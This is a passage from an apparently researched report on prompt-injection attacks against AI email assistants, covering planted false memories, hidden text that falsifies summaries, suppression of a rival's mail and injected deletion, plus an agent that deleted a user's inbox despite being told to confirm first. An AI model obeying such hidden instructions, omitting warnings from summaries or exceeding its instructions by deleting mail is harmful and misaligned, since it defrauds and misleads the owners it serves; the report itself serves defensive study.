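| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

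MiniMax stored the false memory in almost every attended run, but its replies usually revealed the attack because they included its intermediate reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that as models get better at leaving this reasoning out of their replies, owners may find it harder to notice a planted memory.

The researchers also tried five cruder, hand-written attacks, all built around a plain order to save something silently. None succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a test with only familiar injections would have missed the problem.

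The attack also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, succeeding in about 80% of cases in background runs with GPT-5.4. When the researchers replaced OpenClaw's text files with Mem0, a separate memory database, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases.

The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, made OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 misbehave. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a false memory picked at random would presumably work less often. The tests also began after the hostile email had reached the inbox, so no spam filter could stop it, and each run started with clean memory files. Language models did the scoring, and they counted an attack as unnoticed even when the assistant made a vague remark such as "noted", which a careful owner might have asked about.

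### Whether the assistant uses the memory later

A stored entry helps the attacker only once the software puts it back into the model's context. Some assistants automatically load every entry each time, while others search for entries related to the owner's request.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories through documents instead of emails. In tasks where the assistant could use tools, a separate model that chose relevant memories retrieved the false one for 94–98% of new requests on a related topic and 13–18% of those on an unrelated topic. When a false memory was in the context of a related task, the six models acted on it in 60–89% of cases. An attacker who plants a false memory about a supplier's domain can reasonably expect the assistant to recall it when asked about that supplier's invoice.

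They also tried some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 planted the intended memory on each site. Because these attacks had already succeeded once, the result shows that the flaw exists in real products but not how common it is. In their main tests, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change its later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. Zhang and colleagues got much higher figures for the same Claude model with a different attack and agent, so a good result in one test doesn't reliably predict how a model will do in others.

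The closest published match to a supplier fraud is an experiment in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). In the main example, an attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the owner later asks it to email the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers tested 16 scenarios, using emails and calendar invitations, on five memory systems with four models. The systems stored about 98% of the false entries, and about 60% of the attacks later changed the assistant's behaviour.

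Attackers could easily get content stored because most of these systems save nearly everything they process. ExpeL, which was generally the least affected, uses its memories as examples of past work rather than as facts.

In both studies, the attacker's text gains authority when the assistant copies it from an email into memory. The software at least labels the email text as tool output, but the copy in memory may sit beside things the owner really said, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same weakness in assistants, which retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from. Deleting the original email does not remove the copy.

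### What the defences caught

Most defences against prompt injection look for instructions, so they often miss a false memory worded as a polite statement of fact. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections in their emails, it caught 85% of those written as instructions but only 6% of those written as descriptions or polite requests. DataFilter, a dedicated filter, caught none of either kind.

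Zhang and colleagues tested three defences at different points:

- DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email, missed 91.6% of the attacks.
- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases.
- AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what the agent did, missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the agent built with the Claude Code SDK.

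The researchers exposed the attack more effectively by adding a sentence to the owner's request, asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, end-to-end success in attended runs fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The assistant still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The report lets an attentive owner delete the entry, but it is little help to one who skims it. With Sonnet 4.6, 23.2% of the attacks succeeded despite the added sentence.

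Defences designed for memory look more promising. Torres and colleagues built a checker that scores each proposed entry before the assistant stores it. Its checklist includes who supplied the information and whether it could redirect messages or change the assistant's behaviour. With three of the four models, the strictest version let through 15% of the false entries on average. With the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%, apparently because such a small model had trouble applying the checklist. Adding a second check when the assistant retrieved a memory brought the share of attacks that succeeded below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The defence made the assistant only slightly less accurate when answering questions about a simulated working week. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

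Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a system prompt that told the model not to form memories from outside content. With this prompt, Kimi-K2.6 stored only 6.2% of one set of false memories under their original attack, but 64.6% after they adapted the attack to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either test, so the same prompt can protect one model much better than another.

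Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling each memory with its source, keeping a log of changes and asking the owner to confirm sensitive entries.

### From false memories to real settings

There appears to be no published case of a hostile email making an assistant create a real allowlist entry or filter rule in a mail service. The experiments described above changed the assistant's own memory. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite industry reports of planted recommendations, and some companies have tried to plant memories that name them as a trusted source, but these also change memory, not mailbox settings.

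Copilot and Claude can both create rules, and injected instructions have made agents take other actions, so they could probably make an agent create a rule too. But both assistants ask the owner first by default, so an attack would have to get past that step or find an owner who had turned it off. The risk to rules and allowlists is a reasonable inference until somebody tests it, whereas experiments directly support the risk to memory.

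The difference affects where an owner should look first. Someone who suspects a hidden change will probably open the mailbox settings, where a rule is easy to find, but the attack that researchers have demonstrated does not change those settings.

### An approved domain at Carrow Pumps

Suppose a criminal registers a domain that looks like it belongs to Aldine's accounts department. On a Monday evening, the criminal uses it to send Brandt's assistant a polite notice that Aldine has moved its invoicing to that domain. Overnight, the assistant records the domain in its notes as an approved supplier domain for Aldine Seals. Tuesday's digest covers the other mail but omits the notice.

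Three weeks later, an invoice arrives from the new domain with new bank details. It passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the criminal owns the domain. Normally the assistant would warn Brandt that Aldine had never used this domain, but it finds the domain in its notes, skips that check and lists the invoice in the digest as routine mail from an approved supplier. Brandt forwards it to Carrow's accounts staff, who now have a request from a colleague they trust.

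The experiments support the first half of this story fairly well. Assistants store false facts from a single email, often without telling the owner, and use them later when a related task comes up. It is less certain that the false entry would last three weeks. Zhang and colleagues did not test how memories fade, merge or get overwritten over weeks of use, and a busy assistant might have replaced the entry by then, or had a genuine Aldine invoice to compare it with. The mail service could also send the invoice to spam, since a note in the assistant's memory doesn't change how Google or Microsoft filter mail from the domain.

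If Carrow discovers the fraud, it has to find and correct the false information in the assistant's notes, as well as block the domain and delete both emails. The notes still contain the false entry and anything the assistant wrote while relying on it, such as an updated contact record for Aldine with the criminal's bank details. Otherwise, the payment for Aldine's next genuine invoice may go to the wrong account.

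## Getting a competitor's mail deleted or played down

Borrum Gaskets, the rival supplier, is a genuine business that wants a contract. It gains if Helen Brandt never seriously considers Aldine's offer, so it only has to influence how her assistant handles one quotation.

An ordinary company has more to lose from being caught than a criminal does. If Brandt found an email from Borrum telling her assistant to delete Aldine's mail, Borrum would lose the contract and might well face a lawsuit. So a careful company will probably prefer methods that look like marketing if somebody discovers them.

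### From crowding out to deletion

The table lists six ways to hurt a rival through someone else's assistant, starting with those that need the least permission. The later ones also tend to be harder to notice for an owner who still looks through her inbox.

| What the assistant does | Permission it needs | Where the rival's message ends up | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the attacker so strongly that the rival drops out of its advice | Read and summarise | Inbox | By reading the rival's message |
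| Describes the rival's offer unfavourably | Read and summarise | Inbox | By comparing the description with the message |
| Ranks the message low or leaves it out of the digest | Read and summarise | Inbox | By looking through the inbox |
| Archives the message | Move mail | Archive | By searching for the rival's name |
| Marks the message as spam | Junk mail | Spam folder | By checking that folder in time |
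| Puts the message in the trash | Delete mail | Trash | By checking the trash in time |

Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the spam folder or the trash, so the user has limited time to recover them. Marking a message as spam can also hurt the competitor for longer, because mail services learn from spam reports and may filter out the sender's later mail. A filter rule would have a lasting effect too, but the assistant would need permission to create one.

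An owner who reads only the digest loses most of these chances to notice. If the digest leaves out Aldine's quotation, she will probably miss it whether the message is in the inbox or the trash.

### Making a model prefer one product

Researchers have studied favouritism mostly in AI search engines, which do a similar task when they read competing sellers' pages and recommend one. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them.

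With no attack, Copilot always recommended both of two comparable cameras. When one camera's page contained a hidden instruction, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot was already recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the attack worked by making it recommend the rival less often.

A well-known brand name gave only limited protection. When the invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

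The hostile text can also be on a page unrelated to either product. In another experiment, the researchers gave one page an instruction to promote an invented newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and hide all other news sources. It worked against Copilot in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95–100% for direct attacks, and worked best when Copilot read the hostile page last. In 80% of the successful attempts, Copilot's answer didn't mention the page with the instruction. Nestaas and colleagues note that this gives an attacker plausible deniability. In a mailbox, the equivalent would be a message from an unrelated sender, such as an industry newsletter, that makes the assistant ignore Aldine.

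Some of the attacks contained no instructions. In a few cases, greeting the search engine by name and praising the product was enough. In tests where a model had to choose between plugins (outside services it can call), highly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors also worked. Attacks worked better when their text resembled the user's request. When a page echoed a request for the best camera, the model named only that page's product in 36% of answers, compared with 0–9% otherwise.

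This makes it hard to distinguish marketing from manipulation. Writing a page to match what customers search for is normal practice, and a supplier may call its gaskets the best value without breaking any rule. An injection detector would miss that claim, and judging whether it is misleading requires knowing whether it is true.

One proposed defence has separate models read each document and combines their answers, which limits the influence of any single document. Nestaas and colleagues think this could work for simple facts that several sources confirm, but they don't see how to apply it to a choice between competing products. Brandt's assistant would have the same problem, because most of what it knows about Borrum's offer comes from Borrum.

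The researchers also found that sellers have a reason to copy each other's attacks. With four competing pages, each page did better by attacking, whatever the others did. But as more pages attacked, the search engines recommended all of them less often than if none had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. If Aldine learned that Borrum was planting instructions, it would be tempted to do the same, and Brandt could end up with a worse comparison or none.

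These experiments used models from 2024, so the percentages probably don't hold for current assistants. The researchers also told the search engines to look on a website the researchers controlled, which guaranteed that the models would read the hostile pages. This is a serious limitation for web search, where an attacker must first rank well, but less of one for email, because Brandt's assistant reads whatever reaches her inbox. However, Brandt knows Aldine and may ask about its quotation, whereas a shopper is unlikely to notice that a camera they have never heard of is missing.

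### Companies that promote themselves

Ordinary companies already try to influence what AI assistants recommend. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links to AI assistants that its researchers had seen in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a favourable memory of a company in the assistant. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the businesses sold security products. None of the cases involved hackers or scammers.

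The method relies on links that open an assistant with a request already typed in. A company puts such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The reader clicks and gets a summary, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Some requests tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO means getting a website ranked higher in search results).

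Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Three details limit what it shows about attacks on a rival:

- Somebody had to click. Hostile emails have planted memories without a click in experiments, and Microsoft lists emails as a possible route, but the trend it observed depended on links.
- The companies promoted themselves. None of the prompts Microsoft quotes mentions a competitor or asks the assistant to hide anything. Even its imagined example of "competitor sabotage" involves a service that gets itself recommended first.
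- Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

Self-promotion can still hurt a competitor when only one supplier can win the contract. If Brandt's assistant has stored a note that Borrum is the most reliable gasket supplier, it may put Borrum first in every comparison without criticizing Aldine. The note must be stored in the assistant that reads her mail, so a click that opens a different chatbot would not change her digests.

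This kind of attack leaves better evidence than most. The prompt is part of the link, so a company's security staff can search old mail for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The owner can also look through the assistant's saved memories. Finding a link doesn't prove that anyone clicked it, so the two checks work best together.

### An email that emptied a mailbox

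An assistant needs more permission to delete mail than to play it down, and the best-documented demonstration of deletion comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In August 2025, its *Piloting Claude in Chrome* described tests of an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser for its user. One hostile email posed as an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and stated that no further confirmation was necessary. While processing the inbox, Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the message as probable phishing and did not delete the mail.

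This email was one of 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic ran the tests in a mode where Claude mostly acts without asking. In the normal mode, Claude asks for confirmation before some actions, but Anthropic's examples (publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data) don't include deleting mail.

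A browser agent can also delete mail permanently, which Claude's Gmail connection can't do. The agent works through the Gmail website, so it can use the same buttons as the owner, including the one that empties the trash.

Anthropic's later results are much better. In November 2025, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic still called this a "meaningful risk". In 2026, *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in a test from the pilot succeeded against three newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and moved to stronger attacks from professional testers. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, used 110 browser scenarios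 with ten attempts at each.

| Test | Model | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude in Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Test dating from the pilot, 2026 results | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | 0% | Not given |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 110 browser scenarios, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
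| 110 browser scenarios, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

For the newer models, one set of classifiers screens web pages and emails for likely injections before Claude acts on them. Another checks actions against the user's original request and blocks those that don't match.

None of these figures is specific to mail deletion, and they come from different tests, so the table can't show exactly how much safer a mailbox has become. A low figure may also reflect weak attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time in November 2025, but 16.7% of the time when Anthropic tried stronger attacks against the same model with the safeguards of that time. Anthropic also changed its scoring, but the stronger attacks probably account for much of the difference. The September test has a similar weakness, because Anthropic developed its attacks against an older model and didn't adapt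 them to the models in the table.

Comparing the assistant's actions with the user's request may also work less well when the attacker wants a single quotation deleted. Deleting anything is clearly outside a request to summarise new mail, but if Brandt asks her assistant to clear out old offers and sales mail, deleting Aldine's quotation looks like part of the job.

Other makers' assistants may not do as well as Claude. The same system card gives results from a benchmark that includes attacks that destroy data. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and AI developers. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the most robust model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Makers also differ in what they publish. In a comparison of safety documents from the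 spring of 2026, VentureBeat listed a single test of known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and no injection tests for Google's Gemini 3 models.

An assistant can also delete mail with no attacker involved, as the OpenClaw agent did to Summer Yue of Meta in February 2026. Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost and that Yue had to intervene physically after trying to stop the agent remotely. But the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent attempted to delete her mail.

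The likely cause is also relevant to attacks. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that her inbox was too large for the agent. When a long task fills the model's context, the software compresses earlier material to make room, and an instruction to ask first could get lost. An approval step enforced by the software around the model works even if that instruction is lost.

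### Why nobody misses the message

No company is publicly known to have made someone else's assistant delete a rival's mail. The companies in Microsoft's study promoted themselves, Anthropic's deletion email was part of its own test, and OpenClaw's deletions were accidental. Still, companies are willing to manipulate assistants for commercial gain, and a hostile email has made an assistant delete mail. These tests don't show whether an email can reliably make an assistant remove only one named competitor's message.

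The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Yue noticed the deletions because her agent was removing mail in bulk while she watched, but a single missing quotation would be much easier to overlook.

Aldine gets no error notice, because Carrow's mail server accepted the message, and Aldine is used to quotations going unanswered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aldine sends 50 quotations a month and one in five gets a reply. It expects ten replies, but chance alone will often move the total by three in either direction. If Brandt's assistant trashes one quotation, the expected total falls from 10 to 9.8, a change Aldine can't detect from its sales figures.

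Brandt could find the quotation in the trash, but she would need a reason to look there within 30 days. If Aldine calls in the sixth week, the quotation may be gone and Borrum may already have the contract. The hostile email may be gone too, if it contained an instruction to delete itself. The mail service's logs might still record the deletion, but that entry would be hard to spot if the assistant deletes unwanted sales mail every day.

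Brandt is more likely to notice a missing quotation if she asked for it. If she invited three suppliers to bid and the digest lists two offers, she can ask the third what happened. She wouldn't be expecting an unsolicited offer from a supplier she has never dealt with, so newcomers to a market are probably the easiest competitors to suppress.

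## Putting malicious links and false facts into summaries and digests

An assistant needs only permission to read and summarize the mail to play down Aldine's quotation. The same permission lets it pass on false information, so a criminal who can influence the summary can show Helen Brandt a link, a phone number or false bank details.

This has advantages over an ordinary phishing email. A summary leaves out most of the signs people use to recognise fraud, such as the sender's full address, odd wording or a logo that looks wrong. It can also bring back a message that failed the first time. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, imagines a reader who ignores a suspicious email, then asks an assistant to summarise the inbox and gets the same message back as an urgent recommendation.

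A digest can contain a false statement even if nobody has manipulated the assistant. If a criminal writes that Aldine has changed its bank, an accurate digest will attribute the claim to an email, and Brandt can ask who sent it. The criminal gains more if the digest drops the attribution and tells her to update Aldine's bank details. Arntz describes the aim as turning the attacker's request into the assistant's recommendation.

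### What an attacker might change

| Aim | Example in Brandt's digest | What the attacker gains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a link or phone number | An alert that her password has leaked, with a number to call | Her password | Signing in to the mail service directly and finding no alert |
| Change a fact | Aldine's invoice, with a different amount or bank account | A payment | The original email, or the last invoice Carrow paid |
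| Omit a warning | No mention of Aldine's notice that someone is sending fake invoices in its name | More time before anyone notices the fraud | Only the original email |
| Raise a message's urgency | A stranger's message at the top, marked for action by noon | A hurried reader who opens the attachment | The original email, if she reads it calmly |

An omission is probably the hardest of these to notice, because nothing looks wrong. Raising a message's urgency may not even require an injected instruction, because a summariser can mistakenly rely on the sender's claim that the message is urgent. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) gives the example of a fake "urgent" message from someone posing as an executive, which could change what a team works on first.

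### One hostile message among many

To write a digest, an assistant's model often receives all the new messages in one context and writes the whole digest at once. Nothing ties a line of the digest to a particular email, so an instruction in a trade newsletter could change what the digest reports about Aldine, even if the digest doesn't mention the newsletter.

The best evidence for this comes from outside email. In search engine experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, a page unrelated to the user's choice sometimes changed the answer. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* shows that one email can also affect which other material an assistant reads. In its tests, a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email, and text in the email made Copilot start searching the user's recent Teams messages.

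The published demonstrations of false email summaries mostly involve one message at a time, so they don't show how often one hostile email in a digest of thirty would corrupt the entries for the others. Developers could reduce the risk by having the model summarise each message separately. The model would then have no access to Aldine's email while it read the newsletter. A later step would still have to combine the summaries, and an instruction might reach that step, but only if the first summary kept it intact.

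### A fake security alert in Gemini

Mozilla's 0din programme, which rewards people who report flaws in AI products, published an early case in July 2025. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how a researcher hid an instruction in an email in white text at font size zero and presented it as coming from an administrator. When the recipient opened the email and clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini added a warning to the end of the summary, saying that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a phone number to call.

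The email contained no link or attachment for filters to detect. A journalist at Startup Daily also tried the method and got Gemini to include links to phishing sites. 0din rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and act on the warning. 0din published a working example but no success rate.

Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using this attack in the wild, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). It had already published a defence strategy. IT Brew's *In summary researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025) quotes one part of it, which surrounds outside content with reminders to the model to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. Figueroa wrote that similar attacks on Gemini dated from 2024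 and that the technique still worked despite Google's published mitigations.

Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model reads an email, and scanning the finished summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. The scan would have caught this alert. But genuine emails often contain phone numbers and links, so a strict scan would remove useful details, and even a strict scan would miss a changed invoice amount. Removing invisible text has limits too. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research company Gartner, asked IT Brew what would happen if the attacker put a visible command in a 20-page email, or made the text grey instead of white.

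### Three ways to summarise one email

Permiso, a security company, tested Copilot in early 2026 and found that its behaviour depended on where the user asked for the summary:

- The "Summarize" button in Outlook detected an obvious injection and refused to produce a summary. With longer, more natural emails it became less predictable.
- The Copilot chat pane beside the message was usually more cautious, although it followed the hidden instructions in some email programs.
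- Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

In one demonstration, the added text was an "Action Required" notice about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link. Permiso doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the success rate can't be calculated from its results. They do show that testing one summary button isn't enough for a buyer to evaluate the whole product. A user who gets a refusal in Outlook may also try again in Teams.

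Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10, mainly because the link in the summary could also carry private data. The entry rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high but the possible damage to the integrity of information as low. Without the risk of data theft, the same formula would give a score of 4.3, or medium. A security team that fixes the most severe flaws first may therefore be slow to fix one that only falsifies summaries.

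### Forcepoint's controlled test

The Gemini and Copilot reports show that an attack can work, but neither compares a hostile email with a harmless copy over repeated attempts. The security company Forcepoint did so in August 2026. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes two versions of one email that looked almost identical in Outlook. One was clean, and the other contained hidden text that gave the model different details and told it not to mention the notice or the visible version. The recipient could see 537 characters of the second email, while the model received 1,009, including the 472-character injection.

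The summariser was an Outlook add-in that Gibney's team built for the test. It joined the email's headers and body into one string and sent them to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a system prompt that contained little more than an instruction to summarise. Gibney stresses that the attack was not against Outlook, the model or any named product.

Forcepoint decided which outcomes to count before it ran the test, then summarised each version ten times.

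| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name in the visible email, Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. The same short injection also kept the real name and deadline out of every summary of the altered email. None of the ten summaries mentioned the hidden notice or any contradiction. The clean runs rule out ordinary summarising errors as the source of the false figures.

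Ten successes in ten attempts do not prove that the attack always works. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so the same email should produce nearly the same summary each time. The test therefore shows that the result was repeatable for one email and one model. Even if the runs had been independent, a summariser that followed the injection only 74% of the time would produce ten successes in a row in about one of every twenty such tests. Testing ten different emails would have shown more about how often the attack works.

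The summariser also had no defences. Gibney calls it "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built", which makes it a poor guide to products from large companies. A laboratory test of an unprotected add-in can't prove that the attack works reliably in production conditions, although ReversingLabs reports Gibney saying that the research proves this. The test is more relevant to a small firm that connects a mailbox to a model with a few lines of code and no precautions.

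The experiment also doesn't show whether the same instruction would have worked if it had been visible, because, as Gibney notes, it combined invisible text and an injection without testing them separately. The answer matters for defence because software can remove invisible text much more easily than it can recognise every hostile instruction. Steve Wilson, who founded the GenAI Security Project at the security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that defenders can start by asking why an email contains so much text that the recipient can't see. In Forcepoint's email, nearly half the text was invisible. Genuine newsletters also hide some text, often a line for the inbox preview, so a filter would need to allow some hidden text, and a short injection might fit within that limit.

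Gibney also recommends checking the model's output against the source. Ordinary software could check amounts and dates by searching for each one in the text that the recipient can see. This would have caught EUR 46,200 but not the missing deadline, because it checks only what appears in the summary.

### A campaign aimed at the person and the assistant

On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a real campaign that combined ordinary phishing with a hidden injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in the "From" and "To" fields. It targeted the human reader with a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen passwords or malicious software.

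The hidden text could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, which gave the attacker a second chance if the recipient had overlooked it. The assistant only brought the recipient back to the email, and the attack still depended on them opening the attachment.

The sample is good evidence that attackers are trying this, but it doesn't show that the attack works. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Arntz names an assistant that obeyed the hidden text or a person who lost anything because of it. Arntz adds that hidden text reaches the model only if the tool passes it on when preparing the email. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

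Barracuda's best-known example is closer to Brandt's situation. An invoice email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action to the summary, changing a vendor's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine lists it among Barracuda's real-world examples, but neither Barracuda nor the magazine identifies a sender, a target or a date. It is therefore safer to treat it as an illustration of what an attacker could write than as a second observed campaign.

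Other observers also describe these attacks as being at an early stage. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting with injections and that underground communities were discussing and selling tools for making them, but he had not seen evidence of routine, large-scale use in email. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection, a figure that leaves out anyone who never noticed an attack.

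### Links and codes in ChatGPT's summaries

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, applied the same idea to web pages. In the Firefox browser, the researchers opened a page containing text addressed to the model and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a working link to a site the researchers had chosen. The attack worked on a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on an ordinary page the researchers hosted. Nothing in the answer showed that the link came from the page.

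In another version, the summary displayed a QR code. A reader who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, which bypasses protections on the office computer, such as link filters and the password manager's check that the address is right. ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server automatically, so the attacker could tell when someone had received the summary.

OpenAI first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was first classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026). Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported that OpenAI still appeared not to have fixed it.

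Permiso did not test ChatGPT with a connected mailbox, so its test does not show that the attack works against an email digest. The test is still relevant to assistants that open the links in an email and summarise the pages behind them. It also gives a reason to check, in any assistant, whether a link from an incoming message becomes clickable in the summary and whether the reader can see which message it came from. If Brandt's digest showed the source of each link, she could see that a supposed warning from her mail provider had come from a gasket newsletter.

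### Do readers trust a summary more than an email?

Researchers often claim that people trust AI summaries more than the emails themselves. Permiso calls the problem "trust transfer", meaning that a false alert gains credibility when it appears in the assistant's panel. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind both studies, says in eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that users have learned from long experience to be wary of odd-looking emails but are less cautious with AI-written summaries. Apollo Raines, the developer of an AI code review service, told Arntz much the same.

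These are opinions. Permiso, 0din and Forcepoint measured or demonstrated what the software displayed, but did not report how readers responded. A direct test would show a fake alert to one group in an email and to another in a summary, then compare how many people clicked. Either version could get more clicks, since a password warning at the end of a summary about gaskets might strike some readers as strange.

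The danger doesn't depend entirely on readers trusting summaries more than emails, however. Readers who are equally suspicious of both still see fewer warning signs in a summary, because it omits the sender's address and the original wording. A changed amount requires even less trust, because EUR 46,200 doesn't look like phishing, and a reader who relies on digests to save time has no particular reason to open that email.

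### A false payment instruction on Monday morning

Suppose Brandt's assistant summarises 30 messages one Monday. One is a genuine order confirmation from Aldine. Another is a trade newsletter that a criminal wrote, with hidden text about Aldine's bank account. The digest's entry for Aldine gives the correct delivery date, then adds that Aldine has changed banks and that Brandt should update the account before paying today's invoice.

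The assistant has taken no action in her mailbox, so an approval step would have had nothing to stop. But several checks would expose the lie:

- Opening Aldine's email. The confirmation doesn't mention a bank account, so the instruction must have come from somewhere else. This is easy if the digest links each entry to its source.
- Comparing the new account with the one on the last invoice that Carrow paid. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, but it is a good reason to stop the payment.
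- Calling Aldine on a number from the contract or an old invoice. A number in the digest won't do, because the criminal could have supplied that as well.

Asking the assistant whether it is sure would be a weaker check, because it would probably reread the newsletter, and the hidden text could influence the second answer too.

Carrow's accounts department can also catch the fraud, but only if it doesn't treat Brandt's request as confirmation. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* reports that, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, criminals often target small businesses because they tend to rely on trust and email, not independent verification, when approving payments and changing account details. Barracuda recommends having a person approve payments and vendor changes, but this helps only if that person checks something other than the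 digest.

Brandt would lose the time the digest saves her if she opened all 30 emails. She could open the originals only for entries that involve money, bank details, passwords or an unexpected request to call someone, which might be two or three a day. That rule would catch the false bank account. But if the newsletter had instead made the assistant leave out a warning from Aldine about fake invoices, there would be no entry to prompt her. She would have to look through the senders and subject lines in her inbox to find it.

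Even if she finds the false instruction and deletes it from the digest, the newsletter is still in her mailbox, and the assistant may read it again the next time she asks about Aldine.

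## Getting private mail sent out in replies and forwards

If Helen Brandt's assistant can search her mailbox and send mail, a sender can try to steal her mail as well as put a false line in her digest. Borrum would like to know what Aldine quoted, and the quotation is in her mailbox. A thief might prefer messages that would give access to her other accounts.

### From hostile message to sent mail

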